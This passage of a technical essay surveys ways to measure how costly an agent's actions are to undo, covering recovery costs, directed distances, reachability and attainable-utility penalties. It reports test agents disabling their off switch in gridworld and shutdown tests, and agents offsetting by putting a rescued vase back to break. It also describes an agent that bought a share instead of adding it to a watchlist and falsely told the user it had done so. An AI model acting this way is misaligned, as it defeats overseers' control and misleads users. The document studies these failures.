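Deleting the scratch file is 500 times worse than changing supplier by this ratio, although restoring the file costs £1. When an action is almost free, the ratio mostly reflects how close c is to zero, and when c is exactly zero the ratio is undefined. The ratio also improves when the action itself becomes more expensive. A confirmation step that takes 50p of someone's time would cut the scratch file's ratio from 1,000 to about 2 without making the file any easier to restore.

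Whether an agent should ask first depends on the total loss if the action is a mistake, c + r, because the money spent on the action is lost as well as the cost of undoing it. The total is £30,000 for changing supplier and £10,000 for deleting the archive, although the difference is the same for both. Suppose that one action in 100 is a mistake, and that asking a person costs 50p and always catches it. Asking is then worthwhile if (c + r) / 100 is more than 50p. This figure is about 1p for the scratch file, £100 for the archive on tape and £300 for the change of supplier.

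The ratio is more useful for setting spending limits, because it shows how much recovery cost an agent can cause for each pound it spends. An agent with a limit of £1 could delete 1,000 archives like the one on tape, which would cost £10 million to restore. When the ratio is high, a spending limit therefore does little to limit the damage. The £10 million figure assumes that each restoration costs £10,000. If most of that pays for opening the tape store and hiring a technician, restoring 1,000 archives in one visit would cost much less.

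Both measures also need costs in the same unit. Subtracting two seconds of computing from a week of a lawyer's time requires putting a price on each. The costs may fall on different people. If the agent's owner pays for the action and a customer has to sort out the consequences, a comparison based only on the owner's costs will understate the cost of undoing it.

### Averages and worst cases

When recovery can go several ways, r can take several values. Canonaco and colleagues do not use the expected value of r, the average weighted by probability, because their models include the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

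With assumed probabilities, the calculation for the shopping example is short. Let p be the chance that adding the item to the cart works. Each attempt costs 2, one for the search and one for adding the item, and on average it takes 1/p attempts. The expected cost of undoing an order that has shipped is therefore 10 + 2/p:

| Chance that adding works | Expected cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.2 | unbounded |
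| 0.5 | 14 | unbounded |
| 0.1 | 30 | unbounded |

The worst case is the same in every row, so comparing worst cases misses a real difference between the rows. With p = 0.9, only one recovery in 1,000 needs more than three attempts, and the other 999 cost 16 or less. Most people would be happy with that, but a rule requiring a finite strong budget would reject it.

An average can hide the opposite problem, a rare but very expensive recovery. Suppose restoring a file costs £1 in 999 cases out of 1,000, and £50,000 in the other because the backup is damaged. The expected cost is about £51. An action that always costs £51 to undo has nearly the same average, but carries no risk of a single £50,000 bill that could bankrupt a small firm. A limit set to cover 99.9% of recoveries would also miss this risk, because the limit would be £1.

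Expected cost also stops being useful when recovery might be impossible. If an impossible recovery has infinite cost, the expected cost is infinite whether the chance of that outcome is one in two or one in a billion. To avoid this, someone has to put a finite value on the permanent loss, and that value will often decide the result.

### Directed distances

Another approach treats the cost of getting from one state to another as a distance that can depend on the direction. Mathematicians call this a quasimetric. Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, define it as a function d with two properties:

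- d(x, x) = 0, so staying in place costs nothing.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so the distance from x to z is never more than the distance through a third state y.

An ordinary distance must be the same in both directions, so d(x, y) = d(y, x). Wang and Isola drop this condition because wind, gravity and one-way roads often make travel harder in one direction than the other. They also allow infinite distances, for cases where one state cannot be reached from another.

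If d(x, y) is the cost of the lowest-cost route from state x to state y, then the cost of undoing an action that led from s to s′ is d(s′, s). *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) explains that when every action has a predictable result and costs 1, d(x, y) is the number of steps on the shortest path. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2014) defines a similar distance for actions with uncertain results, based on the lowest total cost of getting from one state to another.

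The second property gives an upper limit on the cost of recovery. In the shopping example, getting from "shipped" to having no item selected costs 10, and getting from there to a full cart costs 2 if adding the item works, so the distance from "shipped" to a full cart is at most 12. Similarly, undoing a long task costs at most the sum of the costs of undoing each step, and it may cost less if there is a shortcut.

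An agent can also estimate these distances from experience. The method in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) makes the estimated distance between states as large as possible without letting the estimate for any observed step exceed that step's cost. Similarly, when two objects are joined by several chains, the length of the shortest chain limits how far apart they can be pulled.

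Wang and Isola tested how much direction matters when estimating distances between 685,230 linked web pages, where a link from one page to another often has no link back. Their directed method estimated the distance between connected pages with an average error of 1.3, compared with 7.5 for the best method that assumed equal distances both ways. But for pages with no path between them, where the true distance is infinite, the directed method gave an average of about 118. An agent that learned recovery costs this way could mistake an impossible undo for a merely costly one, so it would still need a separate check for states with no way back.

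An example from Yamada and colleagues shows why the last part of an exact undo can take disproportionately long. A simplified vehicle can turn and drive forward or backward, but cannot slide sideways. It turns, drives forward, turns back and then drives backward, each for a time t. Because it reversed the two movements in the wrong order, it ends up a distance of t² to one side of where it started. Had it driven backward before turning back, it would have returned exactly. Closing a sideways gap of size g with this manoeuvre takes a time of 4√g (a rearrangement of their result). In the model's units, a gap of 0.01 takes 0.4 and a gap of 0.0001 takes 0.04, so a gap 100 times smaller still takes a tenth of the time. Someone who doesn't need the exact position may do better to leave the gap.

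A directed distance also measures recovery by the shortest route, even if whoever is recovering doesn't know that route. If an expert can restore a server with one command in five minutes, the distance is five minutes. But an engineer who doesn't know the command may spend six hours rebuilding the server by hand, and six hours is then the more realistic recovery time for that engineer's company.

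### Buying at one price and selling at another

Economists have studied the same asymmetry where both doing and undoing have a market price. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, Abel and Eberly (1996) say that an investment has "costly reversibility" when a firm can resell capital, such as machines, only for less than its purchase price. The investment is costlessly reversible if the two prices are equal, and irreversible if the firm cannot resell the capital at all.

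*The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation* (Abel and Eberly, 1995) defines an investment as reversible if the firm can buy and sell capital at the same price with no other costs. Because this definition considers only cost, a firm that sells a machine and later buys an identical one counts as back where it started, even though it has a different machine. That is reasonable for machines, but it would not be for a company's only copy of its customer records, because no market sells a replacement.

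The gap between a machine's purchase and resale prices is the obvious measure of costly reversibility, and even a small gap can have a large effect on when a firm buys or sells. A firm should buy a machine when the extra revenue it would bring in rises above an upper threshold, sell one when that revenue falls below a lower threshold, and otherwise do nothing. An earlier version of *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996) reports that even with a small price gap, these thresholds are closer to those for complete irreversibility than to those for costless reversibility.

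A numerical example makes this easier to see. A machine costs £100 and the interest rate is 5%. Demand grows by 3% a year on average, with a volatility of 20%, and the revenue from one more machine rises with the square root of demand per machine. Extending the 1995 model to allow resale gives these thresholds (an illustrative calculation, not one that Abel and Eberly publish):

| Resale price | Buy when one more machine would earn | Sell when the last machine earns |
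|---|---|---|
| £100 | more than £5.00 a year | less than £5.00 a year |
| £95 | more than £5.89 a year | less than £3.88 a year |
| No resale | more than £6.35 a year | never |

If a firm loses 5% when it resells a machine, its threshold for buying moves about two-thirds of the way to the threshold for a machine it can never sell. When demand is volatile, the firm may soon regret the purchase, and waiting often lets it avoid reselling at a loss. Similarly, when an agent books travel for someone whose plans often change, a 5% cancellation fee can be a good reason to wait until the plans are firmer, even though the fee is small for one booking.

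Costly reversal also makes firms keep things they would not buy again. With a resale price of £95, a firm would neither buy nor sell a machine that earns £4.50 a year. Abel and Eberly call the effect of being stuck with past purchases the "hangover effect". When resale is impossible, firms are more reluctant to buy but cannot sell what they have, so on average they may end up with more or less capital than if they could sell freely. Abel and Eberly's *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* adds fixed costs, which a firm must pay for even the smallest change, and also finds that doing nothing is sometimes best.

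If an agent mislabels a folder, and the labels would cost £30 to correct but only £20 to leave, the owner will sensibly leave them. The mistake then costs £20, so the recovery cost is only an upper limit on the loss when the owner can choose to live with the result. A record of completed recoveries would not include this loss.

It is hard to tell how costly reversal is from how often it happens. In *Does Costly Reversibility Matter for U.S. Public Firms?*, Bai, Li and colleagues found that only 5.79% of firms' investment rates were negative, meaning that the firm reduced its capital, while 92.75% were positive. They see this as strong evidence of costly reversibility and support that interpretation with an investment model that reproduces the pattern. The percentages alone would be weaker evidence, since a growing firm has little reason to sell its machines. Likewise, if people rarely undo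 what an agent has done, the agent may be making few mistakes, or its mistakes may be too costly to fix.

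## Reachability as a measure of irreversibility

Reachability measures how likely an agent is to get back to a given state if it tries, and how quickly. Records of past recoveries, by contrast, cover only the actions that someone chose to undo.

### Turning steps into a score

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ_r^N].

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, E is the average over chance, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. Taking the maximum assumes that the agent uses the best policy available. If the agent never reaches y, γ_r^N counts as 0, so R always lies between 0 and 1. Expected recovery cost, by contrast, is infinite if there is any chance that recovery fails.

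Two rules are enough to calculate R. R(y; y) = 1, because the agent is already there. From any other state,

R(x; y) = γ_r × max over a of Σ_z p(z | x, a) R(z; y).

The agent picks the action with the highest average reachability one step later, and the current state's reachability is that average multiplied by γ_r. In the earlier example of the file called "final", renaming it to "draft" works with probability 0.9. With γ_r = 0.99, the reachability of "draft" is R = 0.99 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × R), so R is about 0.989. For the sent email, no action leads back to "unsent", so R is 0.

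The unreachability penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline), where the baseline is the state with which the agent's effects are compared. If the baseline is the state just before the action and recovery is certain to work, the penalty depends only on the length of the way back and on γ_r:

| Way back | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.999 | γ_r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 100 steps | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0 |
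| 500 steps | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ_r = 1, the penalty is the chance that even the best attempt never gets back, so a hundred-step recovery scores the same as a one-step undo. Setting γ_r below 1 gives the longer recovery a larger penalty. But if γ_r is too far below 1, long recoveries become hard to tell from impossible ones, as the 500-step row shows for γ_r = 0.99.

The discounted score also mixes delay with the risk of permanent loss. If an undo takes one step but fails permanently one time in ten, its penalty is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.11. A recovery that always works but takes 11 steps gets almost the same penalty. Treating the two as equal may be reasonable for a scratch file, but a company would much rather spend 11 steps restoring its customer records than take a 10% risk of losing them.

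When every action has a predictable result, R equals γ_r raised to the power of the shortest distance back, so reachability is the previous section's directed distance on a different scale. It has the same limits as any count of steps. In the shopping example, getting back to a full cart takes three steps whether or not the seller has shipped the item (if adding it to the cart works first time). The penalty is therefore 0.03 either way, although recovery costs 12 if the item has shipped and 3 if it hasn't. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the measure includes time but not other costs. If the return, which costs 10, were counted as ten steps, the penalties would be 0.11 and 0.03. But this requires converting money, labour and risk into one unit, as a recovery budget does.

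### One vase or a hundred

Krakovna and colleagues subtract the penalty, multiplied by a weight β, from the agent's reward for its task. An agent that gets a large reward for making an omelette will still break the eggs, whereas a strict ban on irreversible actions would stop it. But plain unreachability is 1 after any irreversible action, so once an agent has broken one vase, breaking another ninety-nine adds nothing to the penalty.

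They illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. A box stands between the agent and its goal. Pushing the box down is the quickest way through, but leaves it permanently stuck in a corner. Pushing it right takes slightly longer, but the agent can push it back later. Unreachability is still 1 in both cases, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it, so the agent and box can't return to their original arrangement. Since the penalties are equal, the agent takes the shorter path.

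A state boundary that left out the agent's position would solve this particular case. Krakovna and colleagues wanted a method that did not depend on someone choosing the relevant features in advance, so they changed the measure instead. Relative reachability compares how well the agent can reach every state s, from where it is now and from the baseline:

penalty = (1/|S|) × Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

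|S| is the number of states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and states that have become easier to reach do not offset the losses. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is anywhere else, while a box pushed to the right rules out far fewer. The corner therefore gets the larger penalty.

How well does this measure the size of the damage? Take n vases, each either intact or broken, and leave out the agent's position, so that there are 2^n states. While all the vases are intact, the agent can reach every one of these states by breaking the right vases. Each breakage halves the number of states it can still reach. With γ_r = 1, the penalty after k breakages is 1 − 1/2^k (an illustrative calculation, not one from the paper):

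| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 1 | almost 1 |

The ranking is right, but the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is only twice the penalty for breaking one. If the baseline is the state just before each action, breaking the tenth vase adds only 1/1,024 to the penalty. Similarly, an agent that permanently deletes files one at a time would receive nearly all of its penalty for the first few.

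### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if nothing but the agent changes the world, but it fails in Krakovna and colleagues' Sushi example. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. Because eating the sushi irreversibly takes the world away from its starting state, the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping the person from eating it. An office agent with this baseline would similarly have a reason to stop a colleague from sending an email.

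The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline creates a different problem. In the Vase example, a vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase is a departure from it. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

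The discount that distinguishes easy undo from costly recovery also contributes to offsetting, because it can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work. An agent with an intact vase can still reach the states in which the vase is broken, but this takes a few steps, while in the baseline the vase is already broken. With γ_r = 0.99, the delay counts as a small loss at every step until the vase breaks. With γ_r = 1, the delay counts as no loss, and the agent leaves the vase alone.

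The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing only at its most recent step. Each action incurs a penalty once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by offsetting it later. By itself, this comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent schedules an email for midnight, the change is still easy to reverse a moment later, and by the time the email goes out, it is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two predicted futures, one following the action and one following inaction, and assume in both that the agent does nothing from then on. They average the reachability over each future, giving earlier moments more weight. The email is sent in only one of the two futures, so the agent incurs a penalty when it schedules the email.

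They tested the combinations on agents that learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, and averaged the results over 20 runs. "Safe" below means that the agent mostly behaved as intended:

| Measure | Baseline | Box | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Unreachability | Inaction | unsafe | safe | safe only if γ_r = 1 |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | unsafe | safe | safe |
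| Relative reachability | Starting state | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | safe | safe | safe only if γ_r = 1 |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | safe | safe | safe |

Unreachability with the starting-state baseline is safe in Sushi only by accident. The starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always 1 and didn't affect the agent's choices.

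The results show what each penalty can achieve with favourable tuning. For every combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best hidden score for success and safety. A company deploying an agent has no such score, which is why it wants a penalty. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. Agents using relative reachability with the inaction baseline disabled the switch, probably because a running agent can reach more states than one that has been switched off, and the formula penalises only losses of reachability. Penalising gains as well stopped this, but it also discourages useful changes, and in the Vase example it brought offsetting back even with γ_r = 1.

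Even the stepwise baseline works only if inaction is a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent does nothing at any point, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car leaves things no worse than the baseline. Following the road would be a better default, but someone would have to define a suitable default for every task.

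### Learning reversibility from experience

Calculating R exactly requires a model of how the world works. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error, do not normally have a model good enough to judge reversibility. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers developed several ways to estimate reversibility from the agent's own experience.

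*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one to perform a task and one to put everything back afterwards. Before each action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy would do after it. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. When it falls below a threshold, the agent abandons the action and starts the reset. If several resets in a row fail, a person has to restore the environment.

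In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. It needed about a tenth as many with a simulated cheetah running near a cliff, and the cheetah also learned to run better.

The estimate differs from R because it depends on what the reset policy has learned so far, not on the best possible policy. Early in training, many recoverable states therefore appear unrecoverable. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state before it has visited that state or a similar one. This is acceptable when the agent is pushing a simulated puck, but not when it could delete a company's only copy of its accounts. They also treat all manual resets as equally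 bad, although replacing a broken glass costs more than fetching a block.

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, used a different clue, that irreversible changes happen in only one direction. They trained a function h, which gives each state a number, so that h tends to rise as time passes, with a penalty on the square of each change to keep it from growing without limit. A two-state case shows what the function learns. Suppose a fraction a of all steps go from state 1 to state 2 and a fraction b go back, and let D be h(2) − h(1). Training then maximises

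(a − b)D − λ(a + b)D²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The maximum is at D = (a − b) / (2λ(a + b)). If the steps go both ways equally often, D is 0. If they go only one way, D is 1/(2λ), however rare they are.

Rahaman and colleagues let an agent move at random around a grid, breaking any vase it walked into. The learned function, h, stayed level while the agent moved around and rose by roughly the same amount each time it broke a vase. Breaking a hundred vases therefore counts about a hundred times as much as breaking one. This matches most people's judgement more closely than relative reachability does. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where a player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

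But h depends on whose behaviour produced the data. Rahaman and colleagues imagine training it on data from a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. Broken vases would then come before intact ones, and breaking a vase would look like going back in time. They used random behaviour to avoid such biases, but an agent acting at random rarely gets far in a complex task. When they added a clock to the state, h also reflected the clock's steady advance. Two states can also have the same h with no path between them, so a difference of zero does not prove that an action is reversible.

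In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to judge which of two observations from the same run came first. The classifier can learn from earlier records or while the agent learns its task. If an action leads from s to s′ and the agent often returns to s, then s will often appear after s′ in the records. They proved that the share of pairs in which s comes after s′ is at least half the probability of returning, so if the share is 5%, the agent returns at most 10% of the time.

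This bound applies only to the agent's current behaviour, so a habit can look like an irreversible change. An agent that always checks the calendar after the inbox will produce records in which the order never varies, though nothing prevents it from going back. A second bound covers all possible behaviour if the agent tries every action with probability at least ρ. It rules out an undo within K steps only when the share is below ρ^K / 2. In one of the paper's Sokoban examples, a push against a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo. For an agent that chooses among four moves at random, the share would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion, so the bound is of little use for long recoveries.

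The method nevertheless worked well in practice. In Sokoban, the estimates closely matched the true answers, and an agent penalized for moves that looked irreversible learned to solve all 1,000 test levels. Grinsztajn and colleagues also tried rejecting such moves outright. In a garden where walking on the grass spoils it, an agent with this filter learned to reach its goal without once stepping on the grass, but it learned more slowly. The filter had first been trained on the records of an earlier agent that walked at random and spoiled grass in the process.

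Later work used these estimates to help agents ask for help and repair mistakes. The method in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when the agent's current state is irreversible, so that the agent can request an intervention. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the classifier of Grinsztajn and colleagues for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and applying a single threshold everywhere. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state, and links this estimate to an explicit rollback.

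*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tested several of these methods in simulated robot tasks with an irreversible region of adjustable size. As the region grew, the methods that train without outside resets, including *Leave no Trace* and *Learning to Undo*, became permanently trapped more often. None became trapped in matching tasks that had the same obstacles but also an escape route, so the obstacles alone were not the cause. Shaik and Venkataraman also identify a blind spot in classifiers based on the order of events when an object is lying on the floor out of a robot's reach, because successive observations look the same, as they would if the object were resting harmlessly on the table.

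Detecting a trap was also easier than avoiding it. In a task with a cube sliding towards the edge of a table, a learned estimator scored 0.976 at predicting falls, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the cube ended up out of reach in 95% of runs, with or without a safety mechanism based on the estimator, because the robot's arm could not get in front of it. Even a mechanism with access to the true answers did no better. In such a case, an accurate warning is useful only for calling a person to help.

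### Reachability with software tools

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes side-effect penalties and learned reversibility as precursors to work on today's tool-using agents. These methods should suit software in some ways, since a test copy of a system is easy to reset, but software has far more states than a gridworld. If each of the 4,000 photographs in the earlier example could have either of two names, the folder would have 2^4,000 possible states, about 10^1,204. Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between all pairs of states, which they say is impractical beyond gridworlds. They suggest using a set of representative states instead. Someone has to choose that set, and a loss that doesn't affect the reachability of any state in it will not count.

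Reachability also does not account for lost information. In the earlier example of a file overwritten with the word "test", writing the old text back takes one step. With γ_r = 0.99, the penalty is only 0.01, even if nobody remembers what the file contained. The penalty is this small because the definition picks the best policy separately for each target state, as if whoever carries out the recovery already knew the target. A measure for software agents would have to use a single policy for all target states, as uniform reversibility does.

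Even when the target is known, it can be hard to establish whether a tool-using agent can reach it. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, collected 129 mistakes that AI models had made in simulated tasks such as telephone support and online banking, and restored the exact state after each one. They then looked for a way to correct it using only permitted actions:

| Result | Mistakes |
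|---|---|
| They carried out a successful correction | 57 |
| They proved from the environment's code that no correction exists | 15 |
| Unknown | 57 |

A successful correction in N predictable steps proves that R is at least γ_r^N. A failed search doesn't prove that no correction exists, because it may have missed a route. Dokme and colleagues therefore required a proof before calling a correction impossible. Shaik and Venkataraman accept a failed search as evidence that a state is irreversible, so some states they label irreversible may have an undiscovered way back. A company whose agent uses a commercial online service usually can't read the service's code, so it would probably have to classify even more cases as unknown.

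An agent may fail to find a route back even when one is known. Dokme and colleagues had 12 models continue from the mistakes, with differing amounts of help. Of the 57 mistakes with a known correction, 12 were never corrected by any model. Even with a repair plan, the best model fully recovered in 54% of cases on the known-correctable mistakes in two of the three test environments. Full recovery also required finishing the task and telling the user, if there was one, about the mistake, so 54% is not an estimate of R. But it shows how far R, which assumes the best possible policy, can overstate what a particular agent will achieve.

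In one of the provably impossible cases, a user asked an agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it ordered one share and told the user that the stock was on the list. It could cancel the order, but nothing could remove the cancelled order from the records or turn back the counter that numbers orders. Because the original state was out of reach, unreachability would be 1, the same as for wiping the user's account, even though most people would be satisfied with a cancelled order. If a system permanently logs each call and the log is part of the state, every call would get the maximum penalty.

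Relative reachability does not solve this, because it gives all states equal weight. Suppose the state records only whether a company's customer database exists and whether a user has dismissed a welcome message, and neither change can be reversed. There are four states, and each change puts two of them out of reach. Deleting the database and dismissing the message therefore both score 0.5.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value. If the two states with a database have a weight of 0.49 each and the other two 0.01 each, deleting the database scores 0.98. But dismissing the message still scores 0.5, because it rules out one state with the database and one without. It scores 0.5 under any weights that treat a dismissed and an undismissed message as equally good. The message counts for little only if the state boundary excludes it or if the measure compares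 what the agent can still achieve, as attainable utility does, rather than which states it can reach.

R also depends on who is trying to return to the earlier state, because it is maximized over the agent's policies alone, with everyone else treated as part of the environment. If an agent deletes a file that only an administrator can restore, R is 0 when the agent has no way to ask for help. If it can ask, and the administrator agrees 80% of the time and restores the file in the next step, R is 0.8 × 0.99², or about 0.78. In both cases, the agent has the same authority and the administrator is equally able to restore the file. If time is counted in the agent's steps, R is also the same whether the administrator spends a minute or a week on the request.

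Dokme and colleagues separate these cases by excluding from the agent's available routes any that need special privileges or act directly on the user's own device. Calculating R separately for each principal, with the maximum over what that principal can do, would help with practical decisions. For the gym's waiting list, R was 0 for the assistant but probably close to 1 for the gym's staff, at least until someone else took the place. An agent that makes such a mistake should report it immediately, since delay reduces the chance that the staff can fix it. When R is 0 for everyone, reporting the mistake cannot restore the earlier state, so the only useful time to involve a person is before the action. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 runs state by state. In nine, they could identify the exact moment when correction became impossible, and in all nine it was the mistaken call itself.

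## Attainable utility as a measure of lost options

Relative reachability gave deleting a customer database and dismissing a welcome message the same penalty, because each action put half of the possible states out of reach. But people value the database for what they can do with it, such as sending invoices and answering complaints. Attainable utility is the most reward an agent could still obtain from a state under a given reward function, and a drop in it measures the loss of such options.

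*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduces attainable utility preservation (AUP), a penalty based on this idea. Its starting point is that designers often give an agent the wrong reward function. They can correct it when they notice, but the correction is no use if the agent has already broken, say, a factory's equipment. Nobody knows what the corrected goal will be, but damage that gets in the way of one goal usually gets in the way of many others, so an agent that stays able to pursue a range of goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

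### The penalty

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but uses them to estimate how much an action would change what it could do. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward under R_i if the agent takes action a in state s and then does as well as possible at R_i. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the formulas are:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

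Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the agent's actual task. Dividing by the scale means that counting all the auxiliary rewards in pence instead of pounds makes no difference. The weight λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks R might be.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's server, with γ = 0.99. One auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step that begins with the website online, and the other pays 1 for every step that begins with the video archive on disk. Both are true now, so doing nothing is worth 100 under each, and the scale is 200 (the figures are illustrative):

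| Action | Website value | Archive value | Penalty | Penalty / scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the website offline; one step brings it back | 99.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Delete the archive; restoring it from tape takes 20 steps | 100 | 81.97 | 18.03 | 0.09 |
| Delete the archive; no copy exists | 100 | 1 | 99 | 0.495 |

If deleting the archive earned the agent a task reward of 0.3 and λ were 1, the agent would delete it if a tape copy existed but not otherwise.

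Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved that if an agent can certainly get from one state to another in k₁ steps and return in k₂, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most (1 − γ^max(k₁, k₂)) / (1 − γ) for any reward function with values between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 1 if each journey takes one step, and about 18 if the longer one takes 20. A quick undo therefore guarantees a small change under each auxiliary reward. The reverse is not true, because even a permanent change has no penalty if it doesn't affect any auxiliary reward.

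### Gains, repairs and delayed effects

AUP penalises gains as well as losses because, as with relative reachability, a penalty that counted only losses would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch.

But the absolute value also penalises repairs. Suppose the archive has been deleted and the agent is restoring it from tape. At each of the 20 steps, continuing brings the archive back one step sooner than pausing would, which counts as a gain. It follows from the definition that, if pausing loses no progress, these gains add up to 18.03 before scaling, exactly the penalty for deleting the archive. Unless the task reward for the repair outweighs this penalty, the agent does better to leave the archive deleted. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a penalty that counts only negative effects. This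 would remove the penalty for repairs, but also the protection against an agent that disables its off switch.

Delayed effects cause a different problem. In Turner and colleagues' shutdown test, the agent is switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. But the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1, because an agent maximizing this reward could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch at the next.

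The solution, as with relative reachability, is to compare rollouts, predicted futures in which the agent does nothing more after the current step. By the end of the rollouts, an agent that disabled the switch is still running and one that didn't is switched off, so the penalty is large. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that such an agent can't plan a series of actions. If it considers jumping, the rollout leaves out any preparation for landing. Similarly, an agent that locks a database table, updates it and unlocks it would get a penalty at the first step as if it were locking the table forever.

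### Tests in small and large worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 if it caused the side effect. For each trial, they generated new auxiliary rewards (30 by default), each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1.

| Gridworld | Behaviour to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Ordinary agent |
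| Damage | Bumping into a person walking past | Ordinary agent |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | Ordinary agent; relative reachability; AUP without a model, with a starting-state baseline, or counting only losses |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Relative reachability; AUP with an inaction baseline |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with a starting-state baseline |

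The full version of AUP passed all five tests, using a perfect model of its world. Relative reachability failed two, but Turner and colleagues expect it would pass them with AUP's stepwise baseline and absolute value. The results are therefore better evidence for using that baseline and absolute value than for measuring attainable utility instead of reachability.

A model-free version learned from experience and couldn't predict rollouts. It passed four of the tests, with performance averaged over 50 trials, but failed Correction, where it left the off switch alone only when λ was above 1. With λ that high, it would not have finished its task in the other gridworlds that have a goal square, because reaching the goal ends the episode. No auxiliary reward is attainable after that, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ, which is negative.

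In Options, about five random auxiliary rewards were enough. Turner and colleagues see this as evidence that the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. This is plausible for a crate in a narrow space, which gets in the way of almost any route, but less plausible for a file that only one department uses.

In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary reward, which came from a neural network trained to compress the agent's view into one number. Across four tasks, AUP reduced side effects to between 28% and about 75% of an ordinary agent's. It earned more reward than the ordinary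 agent in two tasks, about the same in one and less in the fourth.

A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value, prevented more damage in two of the tasks but consistently earned less reward, partly because it discouraged the agent from moving crates that it could put back later. AUP penalized such moves only slightly, as the 2020 proof predicts. But using more than two auxiliary rewards made AUP's results worse, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why.

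### Repair bills and permanent losses

A single penalty can't show whether a loss is temporary. In the server example, deleting the whole archive has a penalty of 18.0 if restoring it takes 20 steps. If the archive reward were instead proportional to the share of the archive on disk, permanently losing 18% of the archive would have a penalty of 17.8.

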